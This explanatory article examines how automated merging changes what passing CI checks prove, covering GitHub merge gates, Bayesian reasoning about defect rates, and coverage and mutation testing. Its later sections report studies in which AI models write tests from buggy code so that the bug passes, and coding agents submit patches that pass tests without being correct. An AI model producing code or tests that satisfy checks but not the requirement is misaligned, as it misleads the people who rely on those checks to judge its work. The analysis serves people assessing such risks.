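# How automated merging changes what passing software checks prove

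## What a merge pipeline checks and who acts on the result

Most software that more than one person works on is kept in a repository, a shared store of the code and its history. Developers usually propose changes in a pull request rather than editing the shared copy directly. Merging the pull request makes those changes part of the shared code. The hosting service blocks the merge until the pull request meets conditions that the repository's owners chose.

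Continuous integration (CI) means automatically building and testing every proposed change. *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023) repeats the standard definition, in which team members combine their work often and an automated build that includes tests verifies each combination. A check is an automated job that reports pass or fail on a change. The merge gate consists of the required checks and any required human approvals.

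For most of CI's history, passing the checks meant that a change was worth a reviewer's time, and the reviewer decided whether to merge it. By 2026, some teams merged changes automatically once the checks passed, including changes that AI systems wrote.

### One change, from pull request to release

Suppose a web shop prints the dates on its invoices month first, and a customer in the UK complains. A developer edits the function that formats the date and adds a test for it. The developer saves the change as a commit (a revision with its own identifying string) on a branch (a line of work separate from the main one). The developer then opens a pull request, which displays the diff (the lines added and removed) and starts the CI jobs. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps and can open pull requests, could also do this work.

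The build turns the source code into a runnable program, and it fails if, say, the edit calls a function that no longer exists. A linter looks for style errors and suspicious constructions. The tests run pieces of the program on known inputs and compare the output with an expected answer, such as 03/04/2026 for 3 April 2026. Static analysis examines the code without running it, for instance to find a variable that might be empty when the function needs it. A security scan searches for known weaknesses, such as a password left in the code or a library with a published vulnerability. None of these jobs can check the code against the customer's complaint, so if the developer misread the complaint and wrote the wrong expected date into the test, the wrong code passes.

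Traditionally, a colleague then reads the diff and approves it or asks for changes, and someone presses the merge button after approval. Busy repositories may add a merge queue, which tests waiting changes on top of one another before merging them. Deployment puts the new version on the shop's servers. If the dates still come out wrong, the team can use a rollback to return the running service to an earlier version, or a revert to undo the merged change with a later one.

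Some pipelines in 2026 have many more layers. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes how changes to Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, are merged. Claude, the company's AI model, writes about 90 percent of that code. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. After it is opened, the required CI covers linting, type checks, tests on several platforms, the build and packaging, and a failure blocks the merge. Agents also look for bugs in parallel while others vote on each finding, and a separate pass checks security. An open finding from the bug or security review also blocks the merge.

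Then a classifier estimates how risky the change is and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. An approved change goes through a merge queue, then a period of use inside Anthropic behind a flag (a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release), and then a gradual release to everyone else. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. A date fix in the lowest tier would need no human approval.

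### The conditions that GitHub enforces

The hosting service GitHub calls its merge gate branch protection, a set of rules that an administrator attaches to a branch, usually the main one. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a new rule blocks only deletion of the branch and forced overwriting of its history by default. The administrator has to turn on everything else, including required checks. Without required checks, collaborators can merge at any time.

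The administrator can require a set number of approving reviews, from people with write permission or from the code's designated owner. To cover changes made after approval, the administrator can also have existing approvals cancelled automatically when the diff changes, and can require someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. Administrators are exempt from these rules by default but can choose to apply them to themselves.

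Required checks are jobs that the administrator selects by name. Other jobs can fail without blocking a merge. Each required check must pass on the pull request's latest commit, and GitHub counts "success", "neutral" and "skipped" as passing. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a job that a condition switches off reports "Success", and a job that depends on a failed job is skipped and might not block the merge. If the shop had required only its test job, and that job waits for the build, a broken build could allow the change to merge untested. Workflow authors can prevent this by setting the dependent job to always run. However, when GitHub skips a whole workflow, for instance because the change touched none of the relevant files, its checks stay pending and block the merge.

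Auto-merge is a setting that merges a change as soon as the gate's conditions are met. GitHub released it in public beta in December 2020 and made it generally available in February 2021. GitHub's *Pull request auto-merge is now generally available* (2021) presented it as a convenience for people tired of waiting for slow CI jobs just to click a button. Anyone with write permission can turn it on for a pull request.

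In *[RFC] Enable GitHub "auto-merge" feature*, the maintainers of LLVM, a large compiler project, discussed whether to adopt auto-merge and whether it is only a convenience. One doubter worried that new developers don't always know how to fix a failing check, and said that pressing the merge button by hand confirmed that a reviewer had seen the fix. With auto-merge on, a bad fix could go in before the reviewer saw it. A supporter replied that the feature is just "press the merge button for me when CI comes back green". Supporters also pointed out that GitHub disables auto-merge when somebody without write permission pushes new changes, and most of the doubts faded.

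That reply holds for outside contributors, but it is much weaker for a coding agent with write permission, because under the same rule auto-merge stays on after the agent's later pushes. Cancelling old approvals whenever the diff changes would make a reviewer look again, but only if the repository requires an approval and an administrator has turned on cancellation.

### What a check records

Each check leaves a small record, which GitHub calls a check run. According to GitHub's *Using the REST API to interact with checks*, a check run belongs to one commit and has a status (queued, in progress, completed) and, once it finishes, a conclusion. It can also include timestamps, a link to further details and notes on particular lines of code. The sample in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for check runs* has a job name, "mighty_readme", a 40-character commit identifier and a start time. The record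 for the invoice fix might show that the job "tests" finished on this revision with "success" at 10:42.

A check result is good evidence that a job ran on a revision and ended a certain way, but weak evidence about the change itself. The record has no standard fields for which behaviors the tests exercised, whether any test touched the edited lines, or who wrote the tests, which matters when the same agent wrote the tests and the code. A job that passes three thousand tests and a job that passes three both get the conclusion "success". The job's logs may contain some of the missing detail, but the merge gate acts on the conclusion.

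It can also be unclear who set a check's result. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, anyone with write permission to a repository can set the state of any status check in it, unless an administrator has set a required check to accept results only from a particular app. GitHub archives check records after 400 days and permanently deletes them ten days later, so a team that traces a fault to a two-year-old merge will no longer find its checks.

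### From a necessary condition to a sufficient one

Early CI often ran after the merge. bors.tech's *What does homu do?* describes the common order, in which a reviewer looked at a change and merged it, servers then tested the main branch, and developers had to fix any failure at once. The Rust programming language project reversed the order of merging and testing. Around 2013 Graydon Hoare, Rust's original designer, wrote a bot called bors to enforce what Huon (2015) quotes as the "not rocket science" rule: "automatically maintain a repository of code that always passes all the tests". A reviewer still had to approve a change before bors would take it up, and bors then merged it only if the tests passed.

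When checks ran before the merge, code that passed also tended to get human attention. In *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018), commits with passing builds received the most code review, whether compared by project or by pull request. This is a correlation, and active projects may have more of both. Still, it fits what maintainers report about their habits. One maintainer surveyed for *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) described the procedure as "If CI is green and PR looks sane, merge."

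Suppose a maintainer merges a change when every required check has passed and a person has read and approved it. Passing the checks is then necessary but not sufficient, because a person still has to review the change. If the rule no longer requires human approval, passing the checks becomes sufficient. The tests are as good as before, but every defect they miss now reaches the shared code as an escaped defect, whereas a reviewer previously had some chance of stopping it.

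Teams first took H out for a narrow class of changes, updates to the outside libraries that programs depend on. These libraries keep releasing new versions, and from 2017 the bots Renovate and Dependabot opened pull requests to adopt them. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that developers merged only 32% of the pull requests from an earlier bot, Greenkeeper, partly because an update that broke their code made them suspicious of later ones, and partly because there were too many. In the paper's own survey of 131 developers, some asked for the bot to merge updates by itself when the tests pass.

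GitHub now publishes ready-made scripts for automatically approving and merging Dependabot's pull requests. One approves any pull request that Dependabot opened. It checks the names of the author and the repository but does not examine the diff. Another turns on auto-merge for patch updates, the smallest kind of version change, to a library the team chooses. GitHub recommends also requiring status checks, because otherwise a pull request can merge without passing them.

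There was a reasonable case for automating merges of dependency updates first. A new version of a popular library goes to many projects at once, so a team can have evidence about it beyond its own tests. Dependabot's compatibility score, for example, is the percentage of CI runs that passed when other projects made the same update, although He and colleagues found such scores too scarce to be very useful. Code that an agent has just written for one repository has no such history in other projects.

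Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop*, online by February 2026, introduced two settings. With auto-fix on, Claude Code watches a pull request and tries to repair any check that fails. With auto-merge on, it tries to merge once all the checks pass. A user who turns on both can start another task and come back to find the first one merged, since even a failed check goes to the agent instead of a person. In GitHub's *One-click fixes for failing Actions with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), by contrast, the agent repairs the failing job, pushes the fix and then tags a person for review. Since September 2026, however, administrators have been able to let GitHub's AI reviewer give approvals that count toward the required number, an option that GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes as off by default.

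How far practice had moved by mid-2025 depends on whether one looks at the merging or at the reading. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests from five AI coding tools, 94% of them from the second and third quarters of 2025. With Cursor, Devin and Copilot, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests, yet fewer than 0.1% ended in a merge that an automated account carried out. People were still pressing the button. (For the few automated merges, Chung and Hassan point out, the logs identify the account that executed the merge and not whoever decided on it.)

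*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests produced jointly by a person and an AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the account that submitted the pull request also merged it in 77.5% of merged agent cases, against 57.6% of human ones. That account may well belong to a person who ran the agent and read its work closely, so these figures don't show that nobody read the code. They do suggest that in many projects the only human judgment behind a merge was the author's own, even before software began merging automatically.

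In at least one company, the volume of code changes has since grown too large for people to read line by line. Anthropic merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). The September figure may slightly overstate the growth. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes a company chart that shows about 17,000 changes a day early in the month and a peak of 30,401 on September 9, so 30,000 looks more like the peak than a typical day. Even 17,000 a day is about one merge every five seconds around the clock.

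## How much a passing check should raise confidence

A passing check should lower the estimated probability that a change is defective, meaning that it does something its owners would reject if they knew about it. How much depends on how often the author's changes are defective, how often the checks miss a defect, and how often they pass a sound change. A team that merges changes whenever the checks pass is implicitly guessing all three rates.

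### From a pass to a probability

In a made-up example, 200 of 1,000 proposed changes are defective, so the prior defect rate, p, is 0.20. The checks pass 40% of the defective changes (the miss rate, m) and 95% of the sound ones (the pass rate, s). The other 5% of sound changes are false failures. The checks therefore pass 80 defective changes and 760 sound ones, so 9.5% of the 840 passing changes are defective.

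In general, a fraction pm of all changes are defective and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)s are sound and pass. The probability that a passing change is defective is therefore:

P(defective | passed) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)s)

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. Work on predicting software defects, such as *The Probabilistic Bounds on the Feasibility of the Defect Prediction Models* (2023), calls the same quantity the false omission rate.

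This number, the 9.5% of passing changes that are defective in the example, is easy to confuse with the miss rate, which is the 40% of defective changes that pass. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, criticized a similar confusion. Earlier work had claimed "95% confidence" that a program was free of faults if a faulty program had at most a 5% chance of passing all its tests. Bertolino and Strigini imagined 10,000 programs, of which 200 are fault-free. All 200 pass, but so do about 490 (5%) of the 9,800 faulty ones, so only 29% of passing programs are fault-free.

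Their formula is the one above with s set to 1, since they assume that a perfect program never fails a test. They also express m in terms of individual tests. If each test has probability t of exposing a faulty program, the program passes T tests with probability (1 − t)^T, which shrinks quickly as T grows. This calculation holds only if the tests are independent. A suite of 3,000 tests with similar inputs may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent tests. Later Bayesian work on reliability, such as Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2023), deals with tests whose results may be correlated.

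### The likelihood ratio

The effect of a pass is simpler in odds. Before the checks, the odds that a change is defective are 200 to 800, or 0.25. After a pass they are 80 to 760, or about 0.105. The pass multiplied the odds by 0.42, which is m/s:

odds after a pass = odds before × m/s

This multiplier, the likelihood ratio, is how often defective changes pass divided by how often sound ones do. A ratio of 1 means both pass equally often, so a pass is no evidence, however many tests ran. A ratio near 0 means defective changes hardly ever pass.

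At least one real tool has a ratio close to 0.42. Meta's Diff Risk Score is a machine-learning model that predicts how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly an incident in the live service. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% go unflagged, as do about 90% of harmless changes if incidents are rare, so the ratio is roughly 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. If a change isn't flagged, the odds that it will cause an incident fall by a bit more than half.

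Signal detection theory, which studies how well people and instruments distinguish signal from noise, has names for these outcomes. If a defect is the signal, a failed check on a defective change is a hit, a passed check on a defective change is a miss, and a failed check on a sound change is a false alarm. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), which is about recommender systems, explains that the theory separates sensitivity (how well signal is distinguished from noise) from bias (how readily a signal is reported). A team that lowers the threshold at which its security scanner reports a defect changes only the bias. The scanner misses fewer defects, so a pass becomes better evidence, but engineers must sort through more false alarms. A more sensitive scanner could miss fewer defects without raising more false alarms.

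### When a second look adds evidence

Suppose a reviewer reads the 840 passing changes and approves 95% of the sound ones, which is 722, and half of the 80 defective ones, which is 40. Of the 762 approved changes, about 5.2% are defective, down from 9.5% before the review. This is the same calculation as before, with 9.5% as the new prior. *Bayesian Statistics in Software Engineering* (2016) describes this kind of repeated updating, in which each calculation starts from the previous result.

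The 5.2% figure depends on the assumption that the reviewer's misses are independent of the tests' misses, so a reviewer who misses half of all defects also misses half of those that got past the tests. If the reviewer instead misses 90% of the defects that the tests missed, 72 of the 794 approved changes are defective, or about 9.1%. Such a reviewer may find plenty of defects overall, but the tests would have caught nearly all of them anyway.

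In the invoice fix based on a misread complaint, the code and its test contain the same wrong date, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. A reviewer is much more likely to catch it by going back to the complaint.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out what happens when independence fails. Some faults are harder to find than others. If one round of testing misses a fault, the fault is probably a hard one for testing, and another round of the same testing will probably miss it too. So repeating a method does worse than multiplying its miss rates would suggest, unless every fault is equally hard for it. For two different methods, A and B:

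P(both miss) = (average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for A to detect also tend to be hard for B, and negative if B is good at finding the faults A misses.

They applied the model to an experiment with two railway signaling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 others tested the programs. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, and another by 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers. On average, readers missed 42.6% of the faults and testers missed 48.3%. If misses were independent, one reader and one tester would both miss 20.6% of the faults, but the fault-by-fault results imply 18.9%. Two readers would both miss 24.4%, compared with 18.1% under independence. The figures for pairs are calculated from individual results, and the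 participants were students, so the exact numbers may not carry over to professional teams. They still suggest that adding a tester to a reader can catch more faults than adding a second reader, even though readers did slightly better on average.

### How automation changes the inputs

Automating the merge doesn't change the formula, but the automation around it can change every input. A new kind of author changes p. If the author writes or revises code to satisfy the checks, m can rise, because the surviving defects are the ones the checks can't detect. Bertolino and Strigini describe a version of this in ordinary debugging, where developers tend to find and fix the easily triggered faults first, so the remaining faults are harder for the same tests to expose.

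This table gives the result for several illustrative authors, all facing the same checks.

| Author's changes | p | m | s | Passing changes that are defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| Fewer defective | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 2.2% |
| More defective | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 21.9% |
| Defects harder to catch | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 15.6% |
| Fewer defective, but much harder to catch | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 10.3% |

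A passing check can leave a 2% or a 22% chance of a defect, depending on who wrote the change. The last row is perhaps the most relevant to coding agents. That author submits far fewer defective changes than the author in the starting example, but a pass is slightly less trustworthy because each defect is twice as likely to pass the checks. So evidence that an agent makes fewer mistakes than people do is not enough to show that its passing changes are safer.

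Rerunning failed checks raises s because unreliable tests block fewer sound changes. It also raises m because a change with an intermittent defect gets more chances to pass. Since s is already 0.95, m can rise much further than s can.

In the example, removing the reviewer raises the share of defective changes from 5.2% back to 9.5%. Adding a second reviewer may help little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the second reviewer also misses 50% of defects. If the two err independently, the share of defective changes falls to about 2.8%. If the second always gives the same verdict as the first, the share stays at 5.2%. Two copies of one AI model might come close to this second case.

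Meta already treats the same evidence differently for different authors. Its system RADAR automatically reviews and merges changes that it rates as low-risk. By default, a human author's change qualifies only if its risk score is among the lowest 5%. Meta's AI coding tool RACER works from runbooks, which are prepared prompts that each cover one type of change. The cutoff for its changes is the lowest 20% for most runbooks and the lowest 50% for those with strong safety records. A runbook's changes can merge this way only after it has gone 60 days with no production incidents, few reverts and few human rejections. Adams and colleagues note that if two runbooks made identical edits, RADAR would still block the one with a history of reverts.

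In effect, Meta is estimating p from each author's record. That makes sense for a runbook that repeats one narrow job. The record would be a weaker guide for a general-purpose agent, whose next task may be very different from its earlier ones. It would also be a weaker guide after a team switches to a new model.

### The rate and the number of escaped defects

The formula gives the share of merged changes that are defective, but the number of defects entering the shared code also depends on how many changes are merged. At 9.5%, 100 merges a day add 9.5 defective changes on average, and 1,200 merges a day add 114. A team that made this increase could truthfully report that its merges were as reliable as before, while having twelve times as many defects to find and repair.

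Even a large improvement in the rate may not offset the growth in volume. If the rate halved while merges rose from 100 to 1,200 a day, 57 defective changes would still get in daily. Keeping the number at 9.5 would require a rate of about 0.8%. With p and s unchanged, the checks would have to miss only about 3% of defective changes instead of 40%.

RADAR has reached more than 25,000 changes a day. At that volume, a defect in one change per thousand would mean more than 25 defective changes a day. A team needs that total to decide how many engineers to have on call, but someone deciding whether to trust a particular change needs the defect rate.

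### When a pass is good enough to merge

Whether a 9.5% chance of a defect is acceptable depends on what a bad merge costs and what the team could do instead. Suppose the alternative is to hold the change for review. Let q be the probability that a passing change is defective, L the average loss from a defective merge, c the share of the remaining defects that the reviewer would catch, and D the cost of the review, including the delay. Skipping the review saves D but adds an expected loss of q × c × L. It is the cheaper choice when:

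q < D / (cL)

With illustrative costs of $50 for a review and $1,000 for a bad merge, and a reviewer who catches half of the remaining defects, the threshold is 10%. A change with a 9.5% chance of a defect just qualifies for merging without review. If a bad merge costs $10,000, the threshold drops to 1% and the same change should wait for review. If a bad merge costs $1,000 but the reviewer catches only a tenth of the remaining defects, the threshold rises to 50%, because waiting for that reviewer gains very little even though the change is no safer.

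How easily the team can undo a change affects L. A wrong color on a button does little harm if monitoring catches it and a rollback takes two minutes. A rollback can't make a leaked password secret again, and it may not restore deleted customer records. A team might therefore merge page layout changes whenever the checks pass but also require a person to approve changes to login or billing, even if both kinds of change are equally likely to be defective.

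*The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality* (Herzig, Greiler and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar cost rule, used at Microsoft to decide whether to run a test at all. The tool, THEO, skips a test when running it would cost more, on average, than skipping it. The cost of running a test includes machine time, at 3 cents a minute, and the chance of a false alarm times $9.60, the average cost of an engineer inspecting a failure. A ten-minute test with a 4% false-alarm rate thus costs about 68 cents per run. The cost of skipping a test depends on how often it finds real defects, how long a defect would stay hidden and how many engineers it would affect.

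In a replay of past work on Windows, Office and Dynamics, the rule halved the number of test runs. But THEO still ran every test on every change at least once before the change reached the main code, so skipping a test only delayed finding a defect. A team that drops human review before merging has no similar later check to catch what it misses unless it builds one.

A bad merge does more harm at some times than at others. At Amazon's Prime Video, a faulty change is especially hard to deal with during a live broadcast, and *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes deployment freezes as the common response. A full freeze blocks every change, however low its risk. At Meta, according to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), a code freeze blocks only changes whose risk score exceeds a threshold, and developers can wait, reduce the risk or ask managers for an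 exception. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) reports a similar move away from full freezes at a large, unnamed company, because they reduced productivity as well as risk.

RADAR's cutoffs are percentiles, unlike the threshold in the formula. A cutoff such as "the lowest-risk 50%" compares changes with one another but doesn't give the probability that any of them is defective. If all changes became riskier and Meta recalculated the percentiles, half would still qualify.

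### What the model leaves out

The biggest practical problem is that teams rarely know p or m. CI logs record failures, and engineers who investigate them can separate real defects from false alarms. But a defective change that passes looks just like a sound one until somebody finds the defect. In the running example, 12% of all changes fail because of a real defect, 4% fail falsely and 84% pass. A team would get the same log if 13% of its changes were defective and the checks caught nearly all of them, or if 40% were defective and the checks missed most of them. About 1% of passing changes would be defective in the first case, and a third in the second.

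Researchers can roughly estimate p and m by retesting benchmark fixes with stronger tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened those tests and reran the fixes from 30 leading agents. Of the 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. If each agent attempted all 500 problems and every fix that failed either set of tests was wrong, then p, the share of fixes that were wrong, was about 0.41, and m, the share of wrong fixes that passed the original tests, was about 0.36. The agents date from 2025 or earlier, so the estimate of p in particular is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

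Even these figures depend on who decides what counts as wrong. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 problems required incidental details of the official fix. They corrected those tests, but excluding the 53 problems lowers the share of rejected fixes to 15.2%. They also treat 53 out of 500 as a 10.6% rate of false rejections, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is a share of problems, not of valid fixes. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 90 of the fixes by hand. Eight of the 60 that the stronger tests had marked wrong were correct, and three of the 30 marked correct were wrong. Earlier studies cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) put wrong-but-passing fixes at 7.8% and 12.75%.

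Maintainers apply yet another standard. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, four maintainers judged about half of the agents' test-passing changes unfit to merge, after an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency. They rejected some of these changes for poor style rather than wrong behavior. They also approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already merged. If the reviewer in the running example approved 68% of sound changes instead of 95%, 7.2% of approved changes would be defective, rather than 5.2%.

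The model also gives every defect equal weight. A misspelled label and a security flaw in the login page each count as one defective change. A program with many faults can also be very reliable if users rarely trigger them. The cost rule has the same weakness if L is a single average. Herzig and colleagues left severity out of their cost model because nobody can know it in advance.

Estimating p for a single change is harder still. The models in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) predict whether a pull request will eventually merge, which is easier to observe than whether it is defective. Even so, they are good enough to sort changes but not to give reliable probabilities.

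A team can avoid some of these problems by measuring the defect rate directly. It could pick 200 passing changes at random and have someone who didn't write them examine each one thoroughly. If 19 turn out to be defective, the estimated defect rate is 9.5%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the team doesn't need to know p or m. The reviewers will miss some defects too, so the true rate is probably higher. The team would need a separate sample for each kind of author, and new samples whenever it changes the agent or the checks.

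## Defects that test suites do not detect

A merge gate's tests strongly affect how often it misses defects. Every test needs an input and an expected result, and researchers call the source of the expected result the oracle. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* lists several possible oracles, including a written requirement, a reference version of the program and a reviewer's judgment.

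A test suite can miss a defect because no test uses an input that triggers it, or because the oracle, the rule for judging the output, is too vague or wrong. The invoice test's oracle was wrong because it was based on a misread complaint.

### A boundary error with every line tested

Suppose the web shop ships orders of $50 or more for free and charges $5 for the rest. A coding agent writes this function:

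```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The agent also writes two tests, one that expects a $0 charge on an $80 order and one that expects a $5 charge on a $20 order. Both pass, and together they run every line and cover both outcomes of the condition. But the condition should be `total >= 50`. A customer who spends exactly $50 pays $5 too much.

If order totals run from zero to $1,000 in whole cents, the function has 100,001 possible inputs and gives the wrong answer for only one. A few random inputs would almost certainly miss it. An experienced tester would know to try values at the limit, but would also need to take the expected charge from the shop's offer. A tester who took it from the code would write a test in which a $50 order costs $5 to ship, and that test would pass now but fail if anybody corrected the function.

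### Coverage and mutation scores

Code coverage is the share of the code that the tests run. Statement coverage counts executable statements, and branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision. The two shipping tests score 100% on both. They would still score 100% without the expected charges, because coverage doesn't depend on whether a test checks the result.

In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small planted fault, such as a changed number or a deleted statement. The tool runs the tests on each mutant, and a mutant counts as caught if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants caught. A few mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them, and careful analysts leave them out of the score.

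Here are five possible mutants of the shipping function:

| Planted fault | Caught by the $80 and $20 tests? |
|---|---|
| `total > 50` becomes `total < 50` | Yes |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | Yes |
| `return 5` becomes `return 0` | Yes |
| `total > 50` becomes `total > 51` | No |
| `total > 50` becomes `total >= 50` | No |

The mutation score is 60%. The last "fault" is actually the correct function, so the tests pass for both the wrong function and the right one. A developer who investigated that mutant would see that no test covers a $50 order, and might then find the bug.

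But if the agent fills the gap by itself, from the code, it might add one test in which a $50 order costs $5 to ship and another in which a $51 order ships free. The tests would then catch all five mutants, for a mutation score of 100%, and the function would still be wrong. Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect changes to the code's current behavior, but it can't show that that behavior is right.

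A test suite's coverage can be much higher than its mutation score, which is the share of deliberately introduced faults (mutants) that it catches. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports test suites with 100% coverage that caught only 4% of mutants.

### Whether the scores predict fault detection

Researchers have argued for years about how well either score predicts a suite's ability to find faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests each from the existing tests of five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it caught.

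Suites with higher coverage usually caught more mutants, but they also tended to contain more tests, and the relationship was much weaker among suites of the same size. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, the rank correlation (which is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated) fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. It fell less for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, where it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 on one of the two measures. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is a useful warning but high coverage doesn't mean a suite is effective.

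That study used mutants in place of real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined that substitution using 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. The paper reports 480 comparisons between a test suite that missed a fault and the same suite with one new or strengthened test that exposed it. In 258 of them, more than half, the suite that exposed the fault had no higher statement coverage than the one that missed it.

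The mutation score did better, rising in 362 of the 480 comparisons. For 73% of the faults, a test that exposed the fault also caught at least one mutant that the old suite had missed. Just and colleagues thought that better mutation tools could cover some of the remaining faults, but they saw no obvious way to cover 63 of the 357 faults. In 37 of those, the developer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm. Mutation tools introduce small errors, so it makes sense that their mutants poorly represent faults that come from misunderstanding the problem.

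Later results seemed to conflict. A 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues found that among suites of equal size, the mutation score had little relationship with detection of real faults. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, traced part of the conflict to a statistical problem. One fault in a charting library was exposed by 42% of the available tests, so practically every random suite of any size catches it, which leaves almost no variation in detection for the mutation score to correlate with.

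Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults to simulate a developer who picks tests one at a time. Picking tests that raised coverage or caught new mutants worked better than picking the same number at random. The best method was to raise coverage until it stopped increasing, then pick tests that caught the surviving mutants. This is good evidence that coverage and mutation scores help a team decide which test to add next, but much weaker evidence for a rule that lets a change merge because its tests reached a fixed score.

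### Tests that AI models write

Most of those tests came from people or from older test-generation tools. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the analysis with more than 100,000 tests from 11 AI models. They had each model write tests for both the buggy and fixed versions of 318 Java methods.

When the models worked from the fixed code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also caught more of the real bugs. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and the mutation score predicted bug detection equally well. Both relationships were weak among suites from a single model, so a team could use the scores to choose a model but not to decide which of that model's suites to trust.

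Zhao and colleagues found that when the models wrote tests from the buggy code, coverage had little relationship with whether the tests found the bug, in every comparison they made. The mutation score didn't help either, because mutation testing starts from tests that all pass on the code as written, which excludes any test that exposes the bug.

One example is a method that compares two pieces of text and should ignore how the program stores them. Given the fixed version, a model wrote a test that passes only if "abc" equals "abc" stored another way. Given the buggy version and the same instructions, the model wrote a test that passes only if the two are not equal, so the buggy code passes.

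The buggy-code case is the relevant one for a merge gate because when an agent submits new code with new tests, nobody knows yet whether the code is right. Meeting a rule that requires 90% coverage of the new lines is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct. The same tests could still be valuable later for catching accidental changes to code that turned out to be correct. The result calls for some caution because the models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2025 and were given the code but no statement of what it was supposed to do. An agent that starts from a bug report has more information about the intended behavior.

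In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined which inputs newer models leave out when they write tests. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash and two smaller models wrote tests for 895 complex Java functions. Where a missing (null) value was a relevant input, the working tests included one only 34.8% of the time. The figure was 38.8% for empty inputs and 23.8% for negative numbers, but above 93% for true-or-false values. The tests also rarely checked error-handling code.

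Like AI models, people favor ordinary inputs and expected paths when they write tests. This may matter more when one model writes both the code and the tests, because a model that overlooks empty orders when it writes a function could easily overlook them again when it writes the tests. Shi and colleagues didn't examine this, since the functions in their study came from existing projects.

### Passing patches under stronger tests

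Researchers who study automatic repair call a proposed fix, or patch, "plausible" if it passes its tests and "correct" only if it meets the requirement. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems, has let researchers measure the gap between the two. Its tests come from the pull requests that originally fixed each problem. Developers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, not to separate every correct fix from every incorrect one. OpenAI notes that such tests can also be too strict and reject valid solutions.

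In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined the patches from three AI tools, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, that had passed SWE-bench. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed because they had broken something the project already tested. A team that saves time by running only the tests near a change risks missing the same kind of defect.

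The researchers then had an AI model write tests designed to behave differently on the tool's patch and the human one. These tests found a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a defect, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With a certain setting off, SymPy failed to create an ordinary point and gave an error saying that its coordinates were imaginary numbers. The human fix corrected the way the library detects imaginary numbers. CodeStory's patch skipped the detection whenever the setting was off. This removed the false error and the tests passed, but the library would also accept points with imaginary coordinates.

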